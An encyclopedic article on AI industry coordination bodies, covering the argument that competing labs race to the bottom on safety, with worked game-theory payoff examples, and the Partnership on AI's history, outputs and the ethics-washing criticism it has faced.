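# Industry coordination bodies in AI, from the Partnership on AI to the Frontier Model Forum

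## The race problem and the proposals for cooperation between AI labs

An industry coordination body is a standing organisation through which competing companies agree on principles, research, standards or exchanges of information. The artificial intelligence (AI) industry has several. In September 2016 large technology companies announced the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that civil society groups and universities later joined. In July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit that focuses more narrowly on frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable ones in use at the time.

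Much of the case for industry coordination bodies rests on an argument about racing. The companies that develop advanced AI, often called labs, compete for customers, researchers and computing hardware, and they benefit greatly from being first. Thorough testing takes time, so a lab that fears a rival may get ahead has a reason to test less, and so does the rival. From about 2014, researchers argued that competing labs would cut corners on safety in this way unless they found a way to cooperate. Their proposals ranged from a one-sentence principle to a promise to leave the race and help a competitor. Critics have called the bodies that companies later founded weak, or a cover for business as usual, and defenders dispute both charges.

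### Why competing labs would underinvest in safety

Companies ordinarily have reasons to sell safe products, because customers pay less for dangerous ones, courts award damages and regulators impose fines. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) concluded that these incentives are probably weaker in AI than in other industries. All three authors worked at OpenAI at the time, so they were describing pressures on their own employer.

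They argued that buyers of AI systems can rarely judge how safe a system is, because even specialists struggle to explain what a neural network does. Developers also have trouble measuring the risk, and an overconfident developer will spend too little on reducing it. Some of the harm falls on people other than the buyer. For example, when a court buys a biased tool for assessing suspects before trial, the tool harms the accused. Damages cannot exceed what a company is able to pay, so the threat of a lawsuit does less to deter very large accidents. Regulation could address these problems, but regulators would need to understand the technology in detail, and a private company can often move to another country.

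Competition makes matters worse, because money and staff used for testing could instead help build the next system sooner, and the first company to market may lock in users and secure scarce data, hardware and researchers. If one lab cuts testing to gain speed, its expected place in the race improves and the other labs' places get worse, so they have a reason to cut testing too. If they all do, they end up in roughly the places they would have held if all had been careful, but their systems are more dangerous. Economists call this a race to the bottom. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built a mathematical model of it for AI, in which the leading team takes more risk when a competitor is close behind.

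The race between AI labs is a collective action problem, in which all would gain if all cooperated, yet each gains by not cooperating. Such problems are sometimes good for the public. In a price war, for example, the sellers would all be better off keeping prices high, and antitrust law (which restricts agreements between competitors that restrain trade) exists partly to stop them from agreeing to do so. Askell and colleagues argue that a safety race is different because outsiders bear part of the harm and the labs themselves would prefer a safer outcome. They count a lab as cooperating if it keeps its investment in safety at an acceptable level, however hard it competes on everything else.

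The argument requires at least a moderate advantage in moving first, which may not exist. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* acknowledges research suggesting that companies that enter a market late often do better, because they can learn from the pioneer's spending and mistakes, and it presents its analysis as a study of the more pessimistic scenarios. It also considers drug companies, which gain from reaching the market early but do not race to the bottom on safety. The paper's most likely explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure have made drug companies pay for their failures. If so, the race problem in AI comes from competition in an industry that does not yet pay for its accidents, and better law could shrink the problem without any agreement between labs.

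### A worked example with invented payoffs

A small example shows what an agreement would have to change. Two labs each choose care (full testing, with a delayed release if the tests go badly) or haste. The first number in each cell is the overall value of that outcome to Lab A, and the second is its value to Lab B. The numbers are invented.

| | Lab B is careful | Lab B is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A is careful** | 6, 6 | 2, 8 |
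| **Lab A is hasty** | 8, 2 | 4, 4 |

If Lab B is careful, Lab A gets 8 points by rushing and 6 by being careful. If Lab B rushes, Lab A gets 4 points by rushing and 2 by being careful. Rushing is therefore 2 points better for Lab A whatever Lab B does. Lab B can reason the same way, so both labs rush and get 4 points each, though each would get 6 if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

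Trusting Lab B does not give Lab A a reason to be careful. Let p be the probability that Lab A assigns to Lab B being careful. Lab A's expected payoff is then 6p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 4p if it is careful and 8p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + 4p if it hurries. Hurrying is better by 2 for every value of p, even if Lab A is certain that Lab B will be careful.

A penalty can help if someone can detect haste and impose the penalty. Let P be the size of the penalty and q the probability of detection, so that haste lowers a lab's expected payoff by qP. Lab A's expected payoff from haste is then 8 − qP against a careful rival, compared with 6 for care, and 4 − qP against a hasty rival, compared with 2 for care. Care is at least as good as haste in both cases once qP reaches 2, and strictly better above that. A penalty of 10 is enough if inspectors catch one breach in five, while a penalty of 4 requires them to catch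 half. A penalty of 1 is too small even with perfect detection.

Repeated interaction can replace a formal penalty. Suppose the labs face the same choice indefinitely, and each responds to a single hasty move by acting hastily in every later round. A lab that makes the first hasty move gains 2 now, because it gets 8 instead of 6, but loses 2 in every later round, because it gets 4 instead of 6. If it values each round at more than half as much as the one before, the losses outweigh the gain. Askell and colleagues make the general point that retaliation and reciprocity support cooperation over many rounds, but warn that very rapid progress would make AI development more like a single round, with no later rounds in which to punish anyone. Retaliation of this kind also means more haste, which harms the public.

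If an accident caused by a lone hasty lab also hurt that lab, through lost customers, emergency regulation or direct damage, its payoff might be 5 instead of 8, with the other payoffs unchanged.

| | Lab B is careful | Lab B is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A is careful** | 6, 6 | 2, 5 |
| **Lab A is hasty** | 5, 2 | 4, 4 |

If Lab B is careful, Lab A does better by being careful too, since 6 beats 5. Mutual care is now stable, but so is mutual haste, because a lab that turns careful on its own falls from 4 to 2. This is called a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together and who settle for a hare when they doubt one another. Care is worth 2 + 4p, as before, while haste is worth 5p + 4(1 − p), or 4 + p. Care is better when p is above two thirds.

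In the stag hunt, both labs can therefore reach the better outcome without inspections or fines if each is convinced that the other is probably careful. Small penalties also help. An expected penalty of 1 lowers the trust that a lab needs in the other from two thirds to one third, though the same penalty achieves nothing in the prisoner's dilemma.

Much of the later argument depends on which game the labs are actually playing, and the answer may differ from lab to lab. A company that thinks an accident is unlikely sees a payoff of 8 where a more worried company sees a 5. Askell and colleagues note that this difference is itself harmful, because the cautious company expects the less cautious one to hurry and so has less reason to hold back. They leave open whether an AI race would produce a collective action problem, and how severe it would be.

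Statements from OpenAI in 2026 fit the stag hunt fairly well, though a company's account of its own motives is weak evidence. In September, according to the Financial Express article *Self-generated prompts & deception*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, criticised firms that say they will be responsible only if other companies are. Yet a lab in a stag hunt behaves that way when its trust is too low. Two months later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed OpenAI's essay *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed shared safety standards between labs. According to the Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, part of OpenAI's reasoning was that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. In the terms of the example, OpenAI was saying that it did not know p. It also reasoned that common standards would keep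 the more cautious labs from falling behind.

### The proposals, 2014 to 2019

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, made an early and influential case for collaboration in developing AI far more capable than people. He worried about a race in which one project might gain what he called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". He argued that collaboration would reduce haste, leave more room for safety work, make conflict between projects less likely and let them share ideas about how to control what they built. He also proposed the principle that developers should build superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity.

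If the two labs in the earlier prisoner's dilemma agree in advance to split their winnings equally, each gets 5 when one is hasty and the other careful, since their total is 10. Against a careful rival, a lab then gets 6 by being careful and 5 by being hasty. Against a hasty rival, it gets 5 by being careful and 4 by being hasty. Care is the better choice in both cases, even without a penalty for haste. The remaining difficulty is whether the winner of a race for world-changing technology would honour the agreement.

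A much slighter proposal followed in January 2017, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, held a conference at Asilomar in California that ended with a list of 23 *AI Principles*. The fifth, headed "Race Avoidance", reads: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." The fourth calls for a culture of cooperation, trust and transparency among researchers and developers. In *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?*, an article for the institute, Conn (2017) explained that all teams have an incentive to race because those that arrive first collect the money, prestige and market power.

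The race-avoidance principle does not specify the safety standards in question or who would notice if a lab cut corners. Its use is in showing signatories that others share their concern. Askell and colleagues called such commitments "admittedly still abstract" but thought them valuable, because cooperation often cannot begin until each party knows this about the others. That is a reasonable claim if the labs are in a stag hunt, where each prefers to cooperate as long as the others do, but signatures would not change what labs do in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by defecting whatever the others choose.

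OpenAI went much further in its 2018 charter. It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and expressed concern that late-stage AGI development might become a race without time for adequate precautions. OpenAI said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It left the details to case-by-case agreements but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

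In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, the danger is greatest when two teams are close together near the end, which is when OpenAI's promise to drop out would apply. A rival that believed the promise would have less reason to hurry. But OpenAI kept the right to judge whether the rival was value-aligned and whether its chance of success had passed one half, and a company in a close race has strong reasons to answer no to both.

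It is unclear whether the clause still stands. OpenAI's website still carried it in August 2026. In October 2025, when OpenAI was turning its business into a public benefit corporation (PBC, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose), it signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The agreement requires the new corporation to publish the charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission", but contains no separate term on stopping or assisting.

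OpenAI's newer statements omit the clause. In *Our principles*, published in April, Altman (2026) set out five principles: democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The nearest equivalent to the clause is his statement that he expects OpenAI will at times need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further. Euronews (2026) noted the omission. Altman neither repeated nor withdrew the commitment, although he promised in the same text to be transparent about when, how and why the company's principles change. In a June policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) said the five principles guide its work.

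In September, Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, asked OpenAI to confirm the commitment and describe how it had prepared to carry it out. The group reads the California agreement as requiring the corporation to adopt the charter as its principles, which goes further than the promise to publish. The clause is still in the published text, but the critics do not know whether the company would act on it. OpenAI's view of the race has also changed. In the charter, it imagined one project pulling ahead and others folding into it. In the November essay, quoted in People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, it prefers competition among many successful companies to "a race in which one company should emerge as the sole winner".

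Askell and colleagues cited the charter clause as one step that companies might take, and then asked more generally what makes cooperation likely. They wrote the choice between care and haste as a condition. If a is a lab's payoff when both are careful, b when it alone is careful, c when it alone is hasty and d when both are hasty, then care is the rational choice when

pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d.

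Each of the five letters corresponds to one factor that favours cooperation. The table applies these factors to the stag hunt above (a = 6, b = 2, c = 5, d = 4), changing one payoff at a time by one point.

| Factor | Meaning | Change in the example | Trust needed for care |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each lab is more confident that the other will be careful | p itself rises | above 2/3 |
| Shared upside | Mutual care is worth more | a rises from 6 to 7 | above 1/2 |
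| Low exposure | A lab that is careful alone loses less | b rises from 2 to 3 | above 1/2 |
| Low advantage | A lab that is hasty alone gains less | c falls from 5 to 4 | above 1/2 |
| Shared downside | Mutual haste is worth less | d falls from 4 to 3 | above 1/2 |

The four payoff changes have equal effects only because of the particular numbers chosen. In the prisoner's dilemma, a one-point change to any single payoff would not be enough. The payoffs are a lab's expectations, so new evidence can change them as well as events. A lab that learns how dangerous mutual haste would be has a lower d, even if nothing outside the lab has changed. Trust and distrust are both self-reinforcing, which is why the paper warned against needlessly hostile talk about AI races.

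They drew four strategies from the factors, and chose them as steps likely to do some good and unlikely to do much harm:

- **Correcting mistaken beliefs.** Examples are the belief that developers can safely ignore safety risks, and the belief that the interests of rival labs conflict more than they do.
- **Working together on shared research problems.** Labs could agree on benchmarks, build datasets for safety work, develop methods for verifying what a system can do, or design defences against the misuse of synthetic media, as long as the joint work complies with antitrust law.
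- **Opening development to oversight.** A lab can publish how it makes decisions, explain why it released or withheld a model, admit outside visitors, or pay people who find faults. The authors favour doing this in small reciprocal steps, so that no lab risks much at any stage.
- **Rewarding high standards and penalising low ones.** Rewards and penalties might be social, economic or legal, and some might be particular to AI, such as early access to the newest computing hardware.

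The first three work mostly through beliefs, trust and the cost of being careful. Only the last supplies anything like the penalty P. The paper's evidence from other industries suggests that the penalty matters. Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's self-regulation programme, has a poorer reputation than the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which nuclear plant operators inspect one another and share good practice. One explanation the paper offers is that the nuclear institute has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor the scheme and impose meaningful sanctions.

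They acknowledged that their two-by-two table omits some complications. Labs invest in safety to varying degrees, and a lab may neglect it through lack of foresight, without intending to break an agreement. If the agreement is loosely worded, rivals may also be unable to tell whether a lab is complying, which leaves no clear breach to hold it accountable for. Any real scheme would first have to define what counts as care.

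### Six forms of cooperation

Felstead (2025) gave a more detailed list of ways labs could cooperate in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, a legal paper on antitrust reform. The list included joint safety testing, reports of accidents and near misses, shared safety methods, pooled computing power, jointly built test models, common standards, and an agreement to pause development when a model crosses a safety threshold. Felstead thought a convening body such as the Forum was well suited to setting general principles, making joint policy statements and exchanging some information, but that direct agreements between labs were better for binding commitments and deeper technical work.

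These proposals and the earlier ones can be grouped into six levels. A company would generally give up more of its freedom at each level than at the one below.

| Rung | What the companies do | How it bears on the race |
|---|---|---|
| Shared principles | Sign a common statement of aims | Each learns that the others profess the same concern |
| Shared research | Fund or carry out safety work together | Care becomes cheaper |
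| Exchange of information | Tell one another about vulnerabilities, incidents and methods | Each has better grounds for trust or distrust |
| Common standards | Agree which tests and safeguards count as careful | A breach becomes recognisable |
| Verified compliance | Let someone else check, with consequences for failure | Haste carries a risk of detection and a cost |
| Agreements on pace or assistance | Slow down together, pause, or help a rival | The reward for getting ahead shrinks |

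The Asilomar principle belongs on the bottom rung and the charter clause on the top one. OpenAI made its promise without the rungs in between, since no common standard defined a safety-conscious project and no outsider would check whether the clause's conditions had been met. If labs face something like a stag hunt, the first four rungs could be enough to keep them careful. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma those rungs are not enough, and labs would need verified compliance and agreements on pace or assistance. These are also the hardest to obtain, because companies must submit to outside judgement or give up a lead, and because agreements between competitors to slow down are the most likely to raise antitrust concerns.

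The Partnership's founders announced it two years after Bostrom's book but before the Asilomar list, the OpenAI charter and the work of Askell and colleagues, so it could not have been a response to most of these proposals. They did not design it to carry out any of them.

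## The Partnership on AI and the charge of ethics-washing, 2016 to 2021

Researchers at five competing companies started the Partnership. They had been talking for about a year, eWeek's *Google, Facebook, Other Tech Giants Form AI Partnership* reported, and during 2016 they began to discuss a joint non-profit. On 28 September 2016 Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society at IBM Watson's headquarters in New York. Google took part with DeepMind, a London laboratory it had bought in 2014. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, became interim co-chairs. Conn (2016), in *Partnership on AI*, listed the other representatives as Ralf Herbrich for Amazon, Greg Corrado for Google, Yann LeCun for Facebook and Francesca Rossi for IBM.

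The companies had modest aims. In their press release, reproduced in TelecomTV's *Industry leaders establish partnership on AI best practices* (2016), they promised to advance public understanding of AI and formulate best practices. In *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*, Suleyman (2016) hoped the partnership would break down barriers between the AI teams of leading companies. Xconomy's *Tech Giants’ Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI* reported that the founders wanted a "fiercely independent" organisation and pledged several years of funding, without disclosing the sum. The founders said they would not use it for lobbying for the time being. None of these aims concerned the speed of AI development or the danger that rivals would cut back on testing.

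Apple and Elon Musk, who had helped found OpenAI the year before, were absent from the launch, as ITPro's *Tech giants form ‘ethical AI’ supergroup* pointed out. Apple joined in January 2017, when Tom Gruber, who led advanced development for its Siri assistant, took a seat on the board. That year the companies also added six directors from outside business, as they had promised in the press release. By April 2018 the board included people from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the MacArthur Foundation, the main professional society of AI researchers and OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory. Baidu, the search company based in Beijing, became the first Chinese member in October 2018.

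### What members promised

The Partnership on AI's *Tenets* lists eight principles that members "believe in and endeavor to uphold". Members pledge to spread the benefits of AI widely, listen to the public, support open research on the ethics and economics of AI, answer to a broad range of people, involve the wider business community, and make AI systems understandable.

The sixth tenet lists safety as one of five ways of maximising benefits and addressing challenges. It says members will work to ensure that AI research and technology is "robust, reliable, trustworthy, and operates within secure constraints". The tenets include no test of whether a system is robust enough and no commitment to delay a product that is not. The nearest thing to a prohibition is in the same tenet, which says members oppose AI that would violate international conventions or human rights.

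The Partnership's tenets do not mention racing. The eighth commits members to a "culture of cooperation, trust, and openness among AI scientists and engineers", which could in principle raise each company's confidence that the others were careful. But the signatories promised cooperation in general and did not specify what rivals would need to trust one another about. The Asilomar principle on race avoidance, published four months after the Partnership's launch, was more specific.

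### Who decided and who paid

The Partnership's bylaws require equal numbers of directors from companies and non-profit organisations. Google and DeepMind share one seat, which rotates between them each year. According to Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance*, the directors approve the overall strategy and research framework but do not decide the substance or outcome of individual projects. The Partnership presents this as a safeguard because it prevents a company's director from softening a recommendation that would cost the company money. It also prevents a civil-liberties director from insisting on such a recommendation, so equal numbers on the board gave the non-profits less influence over the published work than it might appear.

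Staff and partners did the Partnership's work, mostly through working groups. Terah Lyons, a former White House technology adviser who became the first executive director in 2017, described these groups to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives in *Written Testimony of Terah Lyons* (Lyons, 2018). Partners chose which groups to join, and each group had one co-chair from a company and one from a non-profit. By then, more than 50 organisations belonged to the Partnership, and they had sent more than 120 people to three groups, on labour, on fairness and accountability, and on safety-critical AI.

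The founding companies supplied the early money through multi-year grants. Every member company makes an annual contribution, and foundations including MacArthur, Ford, Knight and Sloan have also contributed. Companies may not earmark their main contributions for a particular programme, which makes it harder for a funder to buy a result, but a dissatisfied company can still leave and take its contribution with it. Partnership on AI's *Frequently Asked Questions* described the corporate payments as charitable contributions "in the form of membership dues".

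The board must approve each application to join, but the published account of the governance rules includes no inspection of members, no complaints procedure and no penalty for breaking a tenet. In the notation of the worked example, the probability of detection q and the penalty P were both zero. Lyons told Congress that the Partnership would work with those who adopted its recommendations and with those who disagreed, so a member could reject a recommendation and remain in good standing.

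### The early outputs

The Partnership's first long report, published in April 2019, concerned software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will miss a hearing or be arrested again. It grew out of a statement to the Judicial Council of California, which makes policy for the state's courts. California's legislature had passed S.B. 10, which would end cash bail and expand the use of such software in deciding whom to hold before trial. The bill instructed the council to address bias in the tools. The Partnership set out ten requirements covering the tools' accuracy and bias, how officials use them, and transparency and accountability. It found that existing tools largely failed to meet these requirements and advised against detaining anyone on the basis of a tool alone.

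The report resembles the common standards on the ladder of cooperation because it listed what an acceptable tool would need. But the Partnership addressed it to courts and legislators and asked nothing of its member companies. The report's influence is hard to measure. California's voters rejected S.B. 10 in a referendum in November 2020, but the bail industry had also campaigned against the bill, for its own reasons.

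The Partnership's documentation project, ABOUT ML, began in 2019 and came closer to the members' own conduct. Researchers, including staff at Google and IBM, had already proposed several kinds of short record to accompany a dataset or machine-learning model, stating where the data came from, what the model is for and where it performs badly. The Partnership compared these proposals and drew up guidance that a development team could follow from a system's design to its retirement. Such records bear on one cause of underinvestment in safety that Askell and colleagues identified, since buyers who can read about a system's weaknesses are better able to reward a careful developer. The guidance was a draft of a common standard, and its use was voluntary. In 2021 the Partnership offered it to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, as an example for the agency's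 planned framework on managing AI risk.

SafeLife, released in December 2019, was the kind of shared research that makes it easier to develop AI carefully. Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley, who worked for the Partnership, built it as a test environment for reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error to earn points. Its levels are grids where patterns of cells live and die by simple fixed rules. An agent earns points for tasks such as building or removing certain patterns, and the researchers separately measure how much it damages patterns unrelated to its task. Agents trained by a standard method completed their tasks well but did a great deal of damage. Alexander Turner and two colleagues at Oregon State University later used SafeLife to test a method of training agents to avoid such side effects, and reported that it reduced them with a modest loss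 of performance.

In November 2020 the Partnership announced the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of cases in which AI systems had caused safety, fairness or other problems in use. It was meant to serve the same purpose as aviation accident records, which help airlines avoid repeating past crashes. The entries came from press articles and other public reports, not from labs sharing information with each other, so a company could not use the database to learn about a rival's unpublished failures or near misses, which it would need to judge how careful that rival was. The database moved to a separate non-profit in 2022.

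Long-term safety was a small part of this work. The group on safety-critical AI dealt mainly with uses such as health care and transport, where a mistake can injure someone. In her testimony to Congress, Lyons mentioned "containment" once, in a long list of possible subjects for best practice. Of the Partnership's outputs, SafeLife came closest to the general problem of controlling capable systems. The Partnership also did some work on how researchers should publish risky results. None of the six themes in its programme was about racing between developers. Its members had other troubles in 2018 and 2019, amid public arguments over biased software, leaked personal data and the sale of facial recognition to the police.

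### Ochigame's account of "ethical AI"

By 2019 critics suspected that bodies like the Partnership on AI were a form of ethics-washing, the use of ethical principles or bodies to look responsible and avoid binding rules without changing conduct. Critics later made the same charge about work on severe risks and called it safety-washing.

Rodrigo Ochigame accused the Partnership of ethics-washing after working at one of its members, the Media Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He had spent 14 months there as a graduate researcher in the group of Joichi Ito, the lab's director, who resigned in 2019 over his financial ties to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. In *The Invention of “Ethical AI”*, published in The Intercept in December 2019, Ochigame wrote that talk of ethical AI was "aligned strategically" with an effort by technology companies to avoid legally enforceable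 restrictions.

He distinguished between voluntary principles, mild laws that require technical adjustments with little effect on profit, and laws that restrict or ban a technology. He argued that companies favour principles or mild laws and oppose bans. Large companies may even prefer a mild law to none, because they can more easily afford compliance specialists. His example was facial recognition. San Francisco and three other cities had strictly restricted it in 2019, while Microsoft lobbied, most notably in Washington state, for laws that would require bias testing. Research on making such systems fairer supports the milder kind of law, whatever the researchers intend, and companies had been funding much of that research. Ito's own programme, a $27 million fund for the ethics and governance of AI, had a former Google policy executive as its first director.

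Ochigame's evidence about the Partnership came from the statement on S.B. 10. In November 2018 the Partnership's staff asked academic members to contribute, writing that they saw "room to impact this legislation". Ochigame and three colleagues objected the following month. Their research had led them to oppose the tools altogether, because the tools learn from records of arrests and convictions, which reflect where and whom the police choose to pursue. One colleague complained in an internal email that the draft treated the problem as a technical one that better data could solve. Another argued that groups such as the ACLU and MIT lent the Partnership legitimacy and got nothing in return: "Neither ACLU nor MIT nor any non-profit has any power in PAI."

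They urged Ito to leave. He kept the Media Lab in the Partnership but privately agreed with much of what they said. David Siegel, a hedge-fund manager, had suggested to him that search and social media companies set up something like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that writes and enforces rules for American securities firms. Ito answered that industry groups represented civil society poorly and that the Partnership's members "water down stuff we try to say" against algorithms such as risk scores for bail. In January 2019, according to Ochigame, Ito and Suleyman discussed how the promotion of AI ethics had turned into "whitewashing". Ito wrote that Suleyman had wanted the Partnership to be much more than that when he set it up.

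Ito's messages are the strongest part of the article, because he was seeking donations from technology executives and had little reason to disparage a body they had founded. Other parts rest on the account of Ochigame, a participant who had already taken a side and who disclosed that he had volunteered for a group that campaigns to abolish prisons. Neither Ito nor Suleyman answered The Intercept's requests for comment.

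The year before, Lyons had told Congress that the Partnership was not a lobbying organisation and meant to be a resource for policymakers. Ochigame accepted that the Partnership's activities might not meet the legal definition of lobbying, but a statement written to influence how a council applied a bill is hard to describe as only research. The staff did change the text, adding that many experts inside and outside the Partnership thought no one could justly be jailed on a risk score alone, without an individual hearing. Ochigame called this a meek concession. A year later, VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020) described the Partnership as having opposed the use of algorithms in pretrial decisions.

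Both descriptions fit the report, because its objection was conditional. The ten unmet requirements are a reason not to use the tools now, but they are also a list of what vendors or legislatures would have to fix to keep the tools in use. Ochigame's colleagues thought no repairs would be enough, because the fault lay in the practices that had produced the data. Readers who agree with them will see the report as a guide to making the tools respectable, though it will seem stern to anyone who thinks the tools can be repaired.

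Ochigame also offered an explanation for why the companies allowed even that much. None of the major firms in the Partnership sold tools for pretrial decisions, a small and controversial market, whereas Microsoft, Google, Facebook, IBM and Amazon all did business in facial recognition. If he was right, the Partnership would take firm positions only where its corporate members had little to lose. Consistent with this, in 2020 it produced an educational resource on facial recognition but took no position on whether anyone should use it. Its members then included both vendors, such as Amazon and Microsoft, and the ACLU, which was campaigning for bans. Two cases are not many, and the companies need not have applied any pressure, because an organisation that seeks consensus will tend to stay quiet where a member's business is at stake.

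### The wider argument about ethics-washing

In *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation* (2018), the technology policy researcher Ben Wagner proposed several criteria for telling serious ethics programmes from evasive ones. These included whether outsiders take part early and regularly, whether someone independent oversees the programme, whether its decisions are transparent, and whether ethics takes the place of legal rights. The Partnership did well on participation, with half its board and more than half its members from outside business. It had no external overseer. Its record on transparency was mixed, since it named its members publicly but, according to VentureBeat, rarely disclosed which of them had contributed to a particular policy paper.

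The media scholar Luke Munn made the more general objection in *The uselessness of AI ethics*. According to Hendrix (2022), in *Contemplating the "Uselessness" of AI Ethics*, Munn pointed to more than 80 lists of AI principles and was concerned that most used vague terms and often had no means of enforcement. That criticism fits the Partnership's tenets but applies less well to ABOUT ML and SafeLife, which developers can use.

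In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), the legal scholar Elettra Bietti agreed with the critics that companies use the language of ethics as a substitute for regulation, but she objected to dismissing ethics as a whole for that reason. She thought moral argument has value of its own and is needed to judge both companies and regulators. The Partnership's critics relied on moral argument themselves when they said that it is wrong to jail people on the basis of a score. Ochigame had conceded that some of the research was useful, and his complaint was mainly about which research companies paid for. His article remained a point of reference, and Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues reprinted it in *Economies of Virtue* (2022), a collection on capital and AI ethics.

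### Access Now's resignation

Access Now, an international organisation that defends human rights online, joined the Partnership in 2019. In *We just became a member of the Partnership on AI*, it said it looked forward to helping "create and enforce accountability mechanisms" for harms to human rights. It added that ethical principles could only be a first step and that binding safeguards had to follow. Access Now was a poor match from the start for the Partnership, which had no means of enforcing anything.

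Access Now resigned from the Partnership in October 2020. In its letter to the Partnership's leadership, it wrote that it had found "an increasingly smaller role for civil society". It had hoped to affect how companies behave, but "did not find that PAI influenced or changed the attitude of member companies", or that the Partnership had encouraged them to consult civil society systematically. It also objected that, because members held such different views, the Partnership's published work was of little use to an organisation with firm positions. Access Now wanted human rights impact assessments and red lines, meaning outright bans on some uses of AI, and it was campaigning for a ban on facial recognition and other biometric technology that enables mass surveillance. It did not expect the Partnership ever to agree, and preferred to direct its effort at governments, which were becoming more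 willing to impose bans.

Access Now's letter was polite. The group did not use the word "ethics-washing" or claim that companies had set up the Partnership to avoid regulation. Its complaint was narrower than Ochigame's but more damaging in one respect, because Access Now was a member that had joined in good faith to change corporate conduct and had spent a year looking for change.

Lyons replied in VentureBeat that the Partnership was young, with about two years of programme work, and needed more time to shift industry practice. She said incremental choices by corporate members already showed the benefit, citing Facebook and Microsoft's participation in a competition, overseen by the Partnership, to detect deepfakes (synthetic video or audio that imitates real people). She also believed that work on fairness and transparency had influenced how companies handled those issues internally,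 but declined to name the companies. On facial recognition, she said the Partnership judged case by case where it could have the most effect and would not always be best placed to take a stance.

Her account may be accurate, but outsiders could not check it. In June 2020, during the largest protests in US history, Amazon and Microsoft announced that they would temporarily stop selling facial recognition to the police. This was the clearest change member companies made on the technology that year, and VentureBeat did not credit the Partnership with any part in it. This supports Access Now's judgement that outside pressure and the prospect of legislation move companies more than discussion does.

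### The case for a forum that does not police

The Partnership's defenders can accept most of these facts and still think it worth having. Lyons's central argument to Congress was that a gulf between the people who develop AI and the people it affects would limit progress and cause harm. A company's engineers may not know what a risk score does to a defendant, and a civil-liberties lawyer may not know which technical claims are credible. Regular meetings fill some of these gaps in knowledge. The Partnership says in *How We Work* that it believes bringing such groups together is essential if AI is to benefit society.

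Voluntary membership also limits what such a body can demand. Companies would probably not have joined the Partnership in 2016 if it had been able to inspect their products and fine them, and without large developers as members it would have had nothing to enforce. If labs are in the stag hunt described earlier, a forum can help without penalties by giving each company better reason to believe that the others are careful. But the Partnership was poorly equipped to do this because it did not collect the evidence about its members' safety practices that would justify such a belief.

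A convening body can supply research to lawmakers who are writing binding rules and help companies understand what the law will require. But it may give lawmakers who have not yet decided whether to act a reason to wait, because someone appears to be dealing with the problem. Ochigame thought this was the main effect in the United States. He proposed that academic and non-profit members resign publicly and form their own alliance, which assumes that their names were the most valuable thing they gave the Partnership. Most of them stayed, and the ACLU and the Media Lab were still listed as partners for 2025.

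### Baidu's exit

Baidu withdrew from the Partnership in 2020, after less than two years as a member. According to *Baidu Leaves Partnership on AI*, which relayed a report by Wired, this left the Partnership without a Chinese presence. The company reportedly cited the cost of membership and recent financial pressure. Observers linked the withdrawal to worsening relations between the United States and China, though Baidu did not.

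Whatever Baidu's reasons, its departure left the Partnership with no Chinese developer after 2020. People who worry about racing often have competition between American and Chinese developers in mind, and the Partnership no longer had a Chinese developer through which to address it. In 2025 it admitted Concordia AI, which has offices in Beijing and Singapore and works on AI safety and governance. The Partnership describes Concordia as a social enterprise that advises leading AI companies. Concordia can carry ideas between the two countries, but it does not build frontier models.

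### The Partnership in 2025 and 2026

Rebecca Finlay, a member of the board, succeeded Lyons in 2021, first as acting executive director and from October as chief executive. The organisation grew from more than 100 members in 2020 to 126 in 2024 and more than 150 by July 2026. During 2025 it added 13 partners, set up a European steering committee and another for businesses that use AI, and published three reports on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence, according to Partnership on AI's *Annual Report 2025*. Companies provided 53 per cent of its revenue that year and philanthropy 47 per cent, according to the full edition, *PAI Annual Report 2025* (2026). Apple's director of AI research chaired the board.

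The 2025 partner list includes most of the large American developers, among them Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Anthropic. VentureBeat counted Amnesty International, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Human Rights Watch among the members in 2020, but they are no longer listed. The annual report contains no explanation, and organisations leave such bodies for ordinary reasons as well as principled ones. Still, all three are the same kind of group as Access Now. Many civil-society partners remain, including the ACLU, Article 19 and the Ada Lovelace Institute, as does the AI Now Institute, a research centre often critical of the industry.

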